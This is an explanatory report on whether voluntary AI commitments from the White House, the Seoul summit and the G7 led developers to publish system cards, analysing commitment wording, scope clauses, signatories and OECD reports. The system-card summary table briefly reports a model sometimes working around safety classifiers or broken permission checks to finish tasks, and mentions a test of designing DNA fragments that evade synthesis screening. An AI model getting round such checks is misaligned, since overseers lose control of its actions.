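# Government-brokered promises to publish AI model reports, and whether they spread system cards

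## What a system card is and why the cause of its spread is disputed

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes about a model or product it has released. It covers what the system can do, where it fails, how the developer tested it for danger and what safeguards the developer added. Since 2023, developers have usually published one with each major model release. Over the same years, the White House, then the British and South Korean governments, then the G7 group of large economies sought similar openness from AI companies about their models and their handling of risk, relying on promises and voluntary reporting. It is an open question whether those requests caused system cards to spread or only came at about the same time. The answer matters to any government deciding whether to ask companies for this information or require it by law.

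### What one card contains

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is a good example of a long system card, at more than 200 pages. Both names refer to the same model. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has some of those safeguards relaxed, for customers Anthropic has vetted. The card opens with a summary and a short introduction on training data, crowd workers and usage rules, followed by seven chapters of test results.

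| Chapter | Pages | One result that Anthropic reports there or in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks | 14–44 | The model could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but cannot replace rare experts |
| Cyber | 45–58 | The strongest cyber capabilities of any model Anthropic has released |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 59–76 | Somewhat more bad answers to single harmful requests than recent Claude models gave |
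| Agentic safety | 77–89 | Anthropic's best result so far on an outside test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads |
| Alignment | 90–138 | Rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a task |
| Model welfare | 139–165 | A "mildly positive" view of its own circumstances in interviews |
| Capabilities | 166–205 | Better scores than its predecessors on most tests |

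The chapter on catastrophic risks shows how test results lead to a decision. Anthropic has defined two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it significantly helps people with a basic technical background make an existing weapon, and the upper one if it can replace the few specialists able to devise a new one. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two long virology tasks, counting any score above 0.80 as notable, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. In another test, the model had to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus and evade the screening done by gene-synthesis companies. It met all five criteria for one pathogen out of ten. Human experts disagreed about how much the model helped: two chemists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it zero out of four. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model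 had passed the lower threshold but not the upper one, and gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

The developer chooses the tests, sets the pass marks, runs most of the evaluations and writes up the results, and outsiders can check only part of this. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared the card for the preceding model with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The reviewers found that nobody outside Anthropic could reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depended on internal testing tools, private evaluation methods or very large computing budgets. They also objected that Anthropic had reported some declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline", and found comparable problems at the other two developers. This matters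 for any account of how system cards spread, because the number of cards can change independently of what developers disclose in them.

System cards also have no fixed layout. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days after Anthropic's, is a web page that opens with seven numbered points about the safety of the launch. In a 22 September entry in the card's public change log, OpenAI reported that it had corrected health-test scores after finding a misconfiguration. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on the model. The appendix describes a product, which is one reason "system" fits better than "model".

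### Model cards, technical reports and safety frameworks

A model card is the older and usually shorter form of a system card. In strict usage, it describes only the trained model, while a system card also covers the filters, monitors and access rules around it. Fable and Mythos, for example, are two systems built on one model. Few people keep to the strict usage. Some developers put "model card" on documents that others would call system cards, and a review on the forum LessWrong, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), uses both names for Anthropic's 200-page document within a few lines. Where the distinction doesn't matter, "model report" here means any public document about one model's capabilities, limits and safety tests.

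A technical report is a research-style paper on how a developer built a model and how well the model performs. It need not include safety tests, so a company can publish a long one and still tell the public little about the model's dangers. The labels overlap here too, since Simula defines system cards as a kind of technical report.

A safety framework is a company's standing policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. The framework sets thresholds before any particular release, and the system card records where one model falls against them. Anthropic also writes a periodic risk report that assesses all its models together, and each new system card explains how the new model changes that assessment. A company can publish either a framework or system cards without the other, and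 governments have asked for both kinds of document at different times.

### What governments asked for

In this report, a commitment is a public promise that a company makes at a government's request and that no law enforces. A company that makes one is a signatory. Two of the three main instruments are commitments, and the third is a voluntary questionnaire.

In July 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from seven companies, including a promise of public reports on significant new models, and set them out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more companies signed that September and Apple in July 2024, which made 16, by the count of Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

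On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments secured the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from another group of 16 companies. This group overlapped with the first, and the UK government announced that it included companies from China and the Middle East. The main document these companies promised was a safety framework, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. More companies had joined by February 2025.

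The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, launched the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process in February 2025. Organisations answer questions about their own practices more than about any one model, and 24 had done so by late November 2025 (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*).

### Five explanations

No one can observe what developers would have published if no government had asked. Wang and colleagues, who scored the 16 White House signatories on their public conduct, faced the same problem. They recommended that companies report, perhaps six months after signing, what they had done about each commitment, so that readers could tell whether the companies had done anything they would not have done anyway. The White House set up no such check, so rival explanations of the same trend remain.

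The simplest explanation is that the promises caused system cards to spread. Once a company has publicly told the White House that it will report on its models, journalists, legislators and its own safety staff can hold it to that promise. The company also makes someone responsible for writing the report, then reuses the template for the next model.

Peer emulation would produce the same trend without government involvement. Developers adopt a practice because rivals they watch or admire already follow it, and once several publish system cards, a launch without one looks odd. Some readers would now notice the omission. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, and two days later Mowshowitz (2026) was going through the new card chapter by chapter in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

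Laws, or the expectation of them, may also have caused system cards to spread. The White House described its commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", to last until regulation took over. A company that believed this had reason to start publishing early, whether to be ready for the rules, to shape them or to make them seem unnecessary. By 2026 some of the rules existed, and Anthropic names California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the regimes it has to satisfy.

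Demand from customers may also help explain the spread of system cards. A business that builds on someone else's model wants to know what the model does well and where it fails, and Bogen and colleagues note that such businesses may have little to go on beyond public model and system cards. Wang and colleagues found that all 16 signatories reported their models' capabilities, and attributed this to market forces. That explanation fits the capabilities chapter of a system card well, but it is harder to imagine customers demanding 27 pages on the model's welfare.

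The last possible explanation is a common cause behind both signing and publishing. A developer with a large safety staff, money for testing and a lot of press attention is likely to get a White House invitation, accept it, and publish reports on its models. Signing and reporting would then occur together even if neither influenced the other.

Several of these causes can operate at once, and they reinforce one another. One of the July 2023 commitments was to establish or join a forum for shared safety standards. That month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. If a developer learned there how its rivals write system cards, it was copying its peers in a forum that the government had asked for.

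### The selection effect

A common cause produces a selection effect in the figures. This is a difference between signatories and other companies that existed before anyone signed, so signing did not cause it. Suppose a company called Alder signs a promise to report on its models and another, Birch, declines. Over the next two years, each releases ten models. Alder publishes reports on nine and Birch on three, and a minister credits the promise with the six extra reports.

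But Alder signed easily because its staff already believed in reporting. Suppose it would have published eight reports without any promise. The gap then splits in two:

9 − 3 = (9 − 8) + (8 − 3)

The first bracket, one report, is the effect of the promise on Alder. The second, five reports, is the selection effect. Nobody can observe the eight reports Alder would have published without signing, so anyone studying the promise's effect has to estimate that number from something else, such as Alder's habits before it signed.

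The scores of the White House signatories give reason to take this seriously. On the scale that Wang and colleagues built from all eight commitments, the seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. The two-month head start is unlikely to explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring date at the end of 2024. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better to begin with. The individual scores are consistent with this. Six of the seven early signers belonged to the Frontier Model Forum by the end of 2024, and those six averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, the same as four of the companies that signed in September. The early group's lead therefore comes entirely from six large developers, and signing early had no visible effect on Inflection's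 score.

This evidence is only suggestive. The scores cover security, watermarking and research as well as reporting, describe a single date, and leave out companies that never signed. The early studies of the Hiroshima framework had a similar limitation. Bogen and colleagues point out that two of them drew only on organisations that had chosen to take part.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

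Dates are the easiest evidence to gather. A promise cannot have caused a report that came before it, and developers had published the first system cards before July 2023, so the promises can at most have spread the practice. The White House's three signing rounds help a little, because researchers can check whether each company began to report, or reported more, after its own signature. If every company changed at the same time, regardless of when it signed, something else probably caused the change. The dates are harder to interpret, however, because a company may begin to publish when it expects to sign or expects a law.

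A second check is to compare signatories with companies that never signed. If both groups took up system cards at the same pace, signing itself seems unimportant. Selection can make this comparison overstate a promise's effect, while imitation can make it understate the effect. Suppose Alder begins to publish system cards because it promised to, and Birch, which never signed, begins because Alder did. The promise led both companies to publish, but comparing them would show no effect.

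When a report is easy to produce and contains nothing embarrassing, all five explanations predict that a signatory will publish it, so publication is weak evidence for any of them. Their predictions differ when the launch date is close and the testing is unfinished, or when the results are embarrassing. A company that takes its promise seriously publishes anyway. One that follows its rivals publishes if they are still doing so, and one that is thinking of its customers publishes the benchmark scores and leaves the safety tests for later. If companies were publishing out of legal duty, their reports would match what a statute requires, where and when it requires them. Judging whether a company kept its promise also depends on the promise's exact terms, especially which models it covers. The July 2023 promise to report covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, so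 a signatory that released a weaker model without reporting on its safety had not broken the promise.

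## The reporting promises made at the White House and in Seoul

The July 2023 promise to publish model reports is the sixth of eight commitments in a three-page White House document, where it takes up one paragraph. Wang and colleagues treat it as the only commitment that obliged companies to publish anything, although the first also includes a smaller promise to disclose information.

### The sixth White House commitment

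Companies promised the White House that they would "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Several terms in that phrase narrow the promise. The White House did not define "significant", so a company can decide whether an update needs a report. "Public" excludes models that a company uses only internally, and perhaps those offered only to a few vetted customers. "Within scope" excludes the most, because it refers to a separate clause on how powerful a model must be to be covered.

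Under the commitment's heading, companies promise to report a model's capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses. The White House specified that the reports should include safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on societal risks, and the results of adversarial testing.

On safety evaluations, companies promised to report only those they had conducted. A company that never tested whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon would have no result to publish, and nothing in the sixth commitment obliges it to run the test. The first commitment fills most of this gap. In it, companies promised internal and external red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults, for all major public releases within scope. The White House listed five areas for particular attention:

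- chemical, biological and radiological risks
- cyber capabilities
- the effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems
- a model's capacity to copy itself
- societal risks such as bias

The companies promised to publish results on dangerous capabilities only to the extent that these are "responsible to publicly disclose", so they may withhold some of what they find. This limit makes sense because a full account of how a model designed DNA fragments to get past a supplier's screening, for example, would help anyone who wanted to do the same. But each company judges for itself what is responsible. None promised to mention that it had left something out, so a reader may be unable to tell whether a company withheld a result or never ran the test.

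A report only needs to cover limitations that affect how people should use the model. For example, a company should disclose that its model often misreads drug doses, because hospitals need to know that, but it can leave out that the model writes dull poetry.

For societal risks such as unfairness and bias, the White House asked companies only for "discussion", which they could supply without measuring anything. For adversarial testing, it asked them to publish the results of the tests they ran to judge whether a model was fit for release. They did not promise to act on what they found, so a company could publish alarming results and release the model the same day without breaking its reporting promise. Soon after the announcement, Ee and O'Brien observed in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, that the companies had not explained how red-teaming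 would affect the decision to release a model, or whether outside experts would test the final version or an earlier one.

In the first commitment, companies agreed to disclose their "red-teaming and safety procedures" in the same reports, which the White House there calls "transparency reports". This addition is useful because a low failure rate can come from a robust model or a weak test, and readers can judge which only if they know who attacked the model, for how long and with what access. Wang and colleagues did not score this promise separately. They divided the sixth commitment into seven yes-or-no items, but their three items on red-teaming concern whether a company did internal and external red-teaming and which risks it covered.

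System cards regularly cover some topics that the commitments don't. The law firm Kelley Drye noted in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* that the companies promised nothing about training data. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers training data anyway, along with the model's welfare, which the White House never mentioned. Anthropic must have had some reason other than the terms of the promise for including those sections.

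### No deadline, format, monitor or penalty

The companies made their commitments "immediately", but the White House set no deadline for publishing a report. A company could publish one with the model or three months later and still keep its commitment. The White House also did not specify a format or length. The terms "system card" and "model card" do not appear in the commitments, and a company could use a web page, a research paper or a blog post.

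No one had the job of checking whether companies kept their commitments, which Wang and colleagues call a key design flaw. The vague wording makes checking hard even for willing outsiders. When two of the researchers independently scored the signatories on 30 items, they agreed on 363 of the 480 judgments, or about 76%, and traced much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the commitments. Within days of the announcement, Tim Fist, a researcher at a Washington think tank, applauded the commitments in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), but wanted companies to have some means of proving that they had met them.

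The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found no enforcement terms in the announcement, but wrote in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that a company that broke its word could still face action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Another law firm, Kelley Drye, went further and argued that the FTC could enforce the commitments as they stood. The agency had already brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy schemes or advertising codes. Kelley Drye counted the promise to report capabilities and limitations among those specific enough for the FTC to enforce immediately.

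The scope clause would complicate such a case, because a company accused of skipping a report could reply that its model was not powerful enough to need one. However, the FTC judges a statement by the overall impression it leaves on an ordinary consumer, and the White House put the scope clause in an accompanying document. In the fact sheet that most people read, companies promised to report publicly on "their AI systems", so an ordinary reader would have expected reports on more models than the full text covers. This gives a company's lawyers a modest reason to favour publication. Kelley Drye concedes that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so courts have had few chances to test the reasoning.

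### When the White House commitments end

The commitments have no fixed end date. Companies "intend" them to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The White House kept this sentence unchanged in the September version, and that month called the commitments "an important bridge to government action".

It is unclear when the commitments end. The sentence does not specify whose regulations count, so a company might point to the rules that California and the European Union have since adopted. The "issues" it mentions also span all eight commitments, which range from watermarks to research on climate change, so a law that required only model reports might end the sixth commitment, all eight, or none. A company that decided a narrow law on catastrophic risk had released it from its promise could stop reporting on bias, which the promise covers but such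 a law might not.

Joe Biden's successor rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues point out that nobody undid the companies' promises. Some companies did become quieter about them. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that Anthropic had removed the 2023 commitments from its website, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded that the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments.

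Anthropic has a web page, updated in July 2026, on how it meets such commitments. Its entry on public reports begins with system cards and lists three related commitments: the G7 code of conduct, the Seoul commitments and the Seoul AI Business Pledge. It does not list the White House commitments of 2023. The list shows which promises the company now connects with system cards, but it is weak evidence about why Anthropic published them in 2023, when the White House promise was new.

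### Public reporting in the Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are longer than the White House's paragraph on reporting but commit companies to less model reporting. The full text is in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies promised to show that they had kept their commitments "by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next AI summit, in France. That summit opened on 10 February 2025, so the original signatories had almost nine months. METR, a research non-profit, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in the December 2025 version of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), out of the 20 that had signed by then.

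Public reporting on models had no such deadline. It appears in a paragraph where the companies "affirm their commitment to implement current best practices", followed by the eight White House commitments as examples, in their original order and mostly in nearly the same words. The sixth example is to report publicly on capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. Here the drafters left out the White House's reference to societal risks and its whole list of what a report should include. A company that signed only in Seoul therefore did not promise in this paragraph to publish safety evaluations or the results of adversarial testing.

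The phrase "current best practices" shows that by May 2024 the British and South Korean governments regarded public reporting as something that good developers already did. If they were right, the reason may have been the White House promise or developers copying one another, and the phrase is consistent with both. But it is hard to credit the Seoul commitments with introducing a practice that their own drafters called current. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the US commitments among those on which the new ones built.

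Two numbered paragraphs near the end of the Seoul text provide another possible basis for model reports. Paragraph VII is a promise of "public transparency on the implementation" of paragraphs I to VI. Those six cover:

- assessing a model's risks, including before release (I)
- setting thresholds for intolerable risk and checking whether a model has crossed them (II)
- choosing safeguards (III)
- deciding what to do if a model's risks reach a threshold, which in the extreme means not releasing it (IV)
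- improving these methods over time (V)
- assigning staff and responsibilities (VI)

On a strict reading of paragraph VII, a company is open about assessing its models only if it publishes what it found for each one, which would amount to the severe-risk chapters of a system card. On a lenient reading, a description of the company's general method is enough, and a safety framework already contains that. The text allows both readings because the companies did not promise in it to publish with every release.

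Paragraph VII also allows more secrecy than the White House text. Companies may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The White House reporting commitment made no exception for commercial secrets. But Seoul signatories should still give the withheld detail to "trusted actors", including their home governments, such as the US government for OpenAI and the Chinese government for Zhipu.

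In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, the policy researcher Haydn Belfield (2025) works out how this might apply to information about a model that a company has yet to train. Belfield suggests that the company could tell the public that its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and give its government the exact security level and the measures behind it. Belfield also stresses that the commercial exception requires weighing costs and benefits, so sensitivity alone does not settle whether a company may keep information private. A training schedule, for example, may be commercially sensitive because it tells rivals when to expect a launch, but schools, job centres and safety testers could use the same dates to prepare. In practice, though, the company does the weighing, and no outsider sees which costs and benefits it considered.

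Under paragraph VIII, companies explain how, "if at all," outsiders help assess their models' risks, the adequacy of their safety framework and whether they follow it. A company that involves no outsiders can therefore comply by saying so. That admission would still be informative, and some companies might involve outsiders to avoid making it.

### Three definitions of a covered model

The White House used one scope clause in July 2023 and another in September, and the Seoul commitments have a third.

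| Text | Kind of model | Power needed to fall within scope |
|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Generative models, including image generators | "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" |
| White House, September 2023 | Generative models | Overall more powerful than the company's own most advanced model |
| Seoul, May 2024 | General-purpose models and systems | "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" |

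The word "current" in the July clause may refer to July 2023, which would fix the threshold at the level of the best models available then. The White House's examples favour this reading because they name particular models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2. "Current" may instead refer to the day of each release, in which case the threshold rises whenever someone releases a better model. The word "frontier" favours this second reading, because the best models of July 2023 would not remain the frontier for long.

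Early commentators did not need to choose between the two readings. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that the commitments covered only the next generation of models. Fist wrote in the CNAS commentary that they left out any system no more capable than GPT-4, as well as specialised systems without GPT-4's breadth. In July 2023 both readings covered the same new models, and they differed only once companies had released models stronger than GPT-4.

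In September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* changed the point of comparison for new models from the industry frontier to each company's own best model, but left the reporting commitment unchanged. This suited the new signatories, few of which were likely to build the world's most powerful model. It also made the promise easier to check, as a company usually knows which of its own models is the best. But the clause fits some companies badly. Wang and colleagues note that some signatories largely do not develop models, and a company with no earlier model has nothing to compare a new one with.

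It is also unclear whether the September clause applies to the seven companies that signed in July. Neither the September text nor the White House announcement of it mentions any change to their terms. Wang and colleagues write that the White House "modified the scope of the commitments", which could suggest that the same terms apply to every company. They scored all 16 companies on their flagship models, which avoids having to settle the question.

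*Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, which the British government published for the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models". The Seoul drafters removed "today's" and added "systems", which suggests that they wanted a threshold that moves over time. They did not explain how many models count as "the most advanced". If only the best one does, most of the 16 signatories would have had no model covered and would have promised almost nothing. The British government called these companies the most significant in the field, so it presumably had a broader group of models in mind.

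### Two releases under the three clauses

An invented example shows the differences. Suppose that one number could measure a model's overall power, and that GPT-4 scored 50 in July 2023. A few years later, a company called Rowan has the world's best model, which scores 100. Cedar, a second-rank company whose best model so far scores 70, releases a new flagship that scores 85. Rowan then releases a cheaper, faster model that scores 80.

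| Clause | Score to beat or match | Cedar's flagship (85) | Rowan's cheaper model (80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, with the frontier measured on release day | Above 100 | Outside | Outside |
| July 2023, with the frontier fixed at July 2023 | Above 50 | Within | Within |
| September 2023 | Above 70 for Cedar, above 100 for Rowan | Within | Outside |
| Seoul, read strictly | 100 or more | Outside | Outside |

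Cedar's flagship is the most important model Cedar has made, and its customers will probably rely on it for their work. But if the July clause's frontier moves as new models come out, Cedar owes no report on it. Cedar would owe a report only for a model that took the outright lead, and it could release flagships for years without taking the lead. Under the September clause, Cedar owes a report every time it improves on its own record. Under the Seoul definition, whether Cedar owes a report depends on whether a score of 85 is close enough to the top for the flagship to count among the most advanced models.

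Rowan's cheaper model is covered only by the July clause, and only if that clause's frontier is read as fixed. Many people may use the model because it is cheap, and it is far more powerful than anything that existed when the White House collected its promises. If Rowan publishes nothing about the model's safety, it can say that it has kept its word, and on most readings it would be right. A fixed frontier, however, covers more and more minor models as the industry improves, until only the word "significant" keeps a company from having to report on all of them.

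Real models are harder to classify than these, because no single number measures overall power. A new model may be better than its rivals at programming but worse at languages, and the White House did not explain how to weigh the two, so the company decides.

Strict compliance is therefore probably not why a developer would publish a system card for a model like Rowan's cheaper one. The company may want to honour the spirit of its promise, find it simpler to report on every model than to argue about each one, or be following its rivals. Reports on new flagship models are better evidence that the promises have an effect, at least among companies that signed the September text.

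### Who signed, and when

| Commitments | Date | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| White House | 21 July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| White House | September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| White House | 26 July 2024 | Apple |
| Seoul | 21 May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu |
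| Seoul | 7 February 2025 | 01.ai, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia |

Apple signed after launching its Apple Intelligence product. The White House announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), does not specify whether Apple signed the July or the September text. If it signed the July text, and the frontier moves as new models are released, Apple would have to publish a report only after building the most powerful model on the market.

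The British government added four more signatories to its web page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on a Friday, three days before the French summit began. Taken literally, the text of the commitments gave the new signatories a weekend to publish a safety framework. The page's update log records only that "additional organisations" had agreed. The news service MLex (2025) identified the four and noted that two of them, MiniMax and 01.ai, were Chinese, whereas Zhipu had previously been the only Chinese signatory.

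Together, the two lists contain 26 companies. Ten signed both sets of commitments: all seven that signed in July 2023, plus Cohere, IBM and Nvidia. Six signed only at the White House, and ten only in Seoul. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is on neither list, which makes it useful for comparison.

Zhipu and Elon Musk's xAI are among the companies that signed only in Seoul. Robert Seamans, a professor at New York University, noted in *Making Sense of Tech Companies' AI Commitments to the White House* that xAI and Apple were absent from the first White House group. Apple signed later, but xAI did not. Neither xAI nor Zhipu made the detailed reporting promise of 2023, which lists safety evaluations and adversarial tests. In Seoul they agreed only to a single phrase about public reporting among the best practices and to the general transparency in paragraphs VII and VIII, and only for frontier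 models. If xAI releases a model without a report, it has at most neglected a best practice that it affirmed in Seoul, whereas a company from the September 2023 group that released a new flagship without one would have broken an explicit promise to publish.

xAI is absent only from the 2023 commitments. In September 2026, xAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a new White House document, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The document is also voluntary, and it centres on independent audits and internal controls. The libertarian Cato Institute welcomed it as a step towards self-regulation in a commentary by Londono (2026), *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*.

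## The Hiroshima reporting framework and what companies publish under it

The G7's code of conduct called for reports on individual AI systems. The OECD's questionnaire for monitoring that code covers companies' general practices.

### From the code of conduct to the questionnaire

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which AGORA dates to 30 October 2023, lists 11 actions for developers. The third is to report publicly on a system's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. The G7 wanted developers to publish transparency reports with "meaningful information for all new significant releases of advanced AI systems".

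The contents the G7 suggested for these reports mostly follow the White House list of three months earlier, from safety evaluations to red-teaming results. Inflection AI, one of the first White House signatories, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code built on those commitments and extended them beyond the US. The G7 added human rights, asked developers to keep their reports up to date, and wanted the reports to be clear enough for customers to interpret a system's output. It also asked for assessment of societal risks, in addition to the "discussion" the White House had requested. It dropped the White House's comparison with the industry frontier, but its own phrase, "the most advanced AI systems", is as open to argument as the Seoul definition.

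The code is also weaker than a commitment, because it could be published without any company agreeing to it. The G7 governments only "call on" organisations to follow it. In the preamble, they promised to develop tools for monitoring whether organisations did so, and the questionnaire grew out of that promise.

G7 ministers took up the task of monitoring the code at a meeting in Trento in March 2024, and the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to do it. Seventeen organisations helped to shape the reporting framework, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and the Japanese companies NEC and NTT. Twenty organisations from ten countries then tested a draft between 9 July and 6 September 2024, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD launched the finished framework on 7 February 2025.

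Model reports are less central to the questionnaire than to the code. Under the code, a developer should publish one for each significant release. In the questionnaire, the OECD asks whether the developer publishes such documents, and a company can answer in a paragraph without disclosing anything about a particular model.

### How a company files a report

The first version of the questionnaire had 39 questions under seven themes:

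1. identifying and evaluating risks
2. managing risks and securing information
3. transparency reporting on advanced AI systems
4. governance and handling of incidents
5. labelling and tracing AI-generated content
6. research on safety and on risks to society
7. benefits to people and the world

An organisation can take part if its home country belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 countries that met none of these conditions in January 2026, even though their governments belonged to the framework's group of supporters. One was the United Arab Emirates, home of two Seoul signatories, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute.

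The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes the rest of the procedure. The company attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff check that the company is from an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they do not check whether the answers are true. The OECD then publishes the full submission and expects a new one at least every 12 months. It estimates that the form takes about three to four hours, depending on how easily the company can gather the information.

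The OECD lists organisations that commit to the code and complete the form under a "HAIP Brand". It can remove an organisation for reasons that include going more than a year without a new report, giving inaccurate information, and acting out of line with its own submission. The White House never threatened its signatories with even this mild a penalty. But the OECD judges a company's conduct against what the company wrote about itself. A company that says it publishes a report with every major model and then stops could lose its listing, while one that honestly says it publishes none would be consistent with its submission, despite ignoring the third action of the code.

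This sanction also depends on somebody outside the OECD noticing a false answer. Late updates are easier to spot, and they are common. At the end of November 2026, nine of the 25 organisations that reported in the first round, including Amazon, SoftBank and the Japanese AI developer Preferred Networks, had no newer report on the OECD's list. All nine reports were more than a year old, and the OECD still displayed them.

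### The first round of reports

| Date | Reports published since the launch | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Around the end of April 2025 | 19 | First publication |
| September 2025 | 20 | The OECD analysed the reports received so far |
| Late November 2025 | 24 | Bogen and colleagues studied these |
| 29 December 2025 | 25 | The Indian company Infosys filed the last report of the first round |
| 2 October 2026 | 56 | The OECD published 31 reports made with version 2.0 |
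| 19 November 2026 | 60 | Four more organisations had reported |

The first 19 reports came from a mixed group of organizations. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI alongside Japanese telecoms companies, small consultancies and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. By November 2025, nine of the 24 participants were Japanese and seven were American.

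Bogen and colleagues, who worked at or with the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, did the broadest study of the first round. They read all 24 submissions, collected 110 survey responses, and interviewed the framework's designers, people who worked for developers or deployers, and people in civil society who followed it. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation. The survey is therefore better evidence of what readers want from the reports than of why companies behave as they do. About half of the respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. Brookings discloses that its donors include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports.

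The submissions ran from 9 to 60 pages, and length was a poor guide to substance. Microsoft's was the longest, according to the appendix by Bogen and colleagues. TELUS Digital, a Canadian services company, filed 43 pages but marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. Anthropic filed ten pages on the whole company, less than a twentieth the length of its 2026 system card for one model. MGOIT, a Romanian business with fewer than ten employees, filed 22 pages.

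Companies also differed in what they reported on. Thirteen described practices across the whole company, ten combined this with documentation of specific models, and one concentrated more on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, meaning organisations that put AI systems to use, while the rest mixed the two or took another approach. If one company describes how a particular model performed in red-teaming and another describes its ethics committee, the two reports give a customer little help in choosing between them.

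Some large developers answered briefly and linked to documents they had already published, including system cards and safety frameworks. Bogen and colleagues concluded that companies under close public scrutiny "may paradoxically provide less granular information", even though they have the staff to provide more. This is a fair criticism of the reports, but a reader may well learn more about a model from the linked system card than from a direct answer. Links do make it harder to compare companies or follow one over time, because a company can revise a linked page at any moment. Bogen and colleagues recommended that companies put the information in the answer itself, even if they have to copy it from elsewhere.

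The wording of the questions caused some of the vagueness. Many took the form "Does your organization do X?", so companies confirmed, for instance, that they had a privacy policy without explaining how they kept personal details out of training data. Most companies did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. They described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores, which a good system card includes.

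### Why companies take part

Arisa Ema and two colleagues interviewed staff from 11 of the first 19 participants in April and May 2025: seven Japanese companies, plus Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Most interviewees had drafted their company's answers themselves. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, sorted their motives by audience:

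| Audience | What the company hoped for |
|---|---|
| International bodies | Recognition as a leader, and a sign that it follows global norms |
| Governments and regulators | Trust, and influence over future rules |
| Business customers and technical partners | Clearer contracts and easier purchasing decisions |
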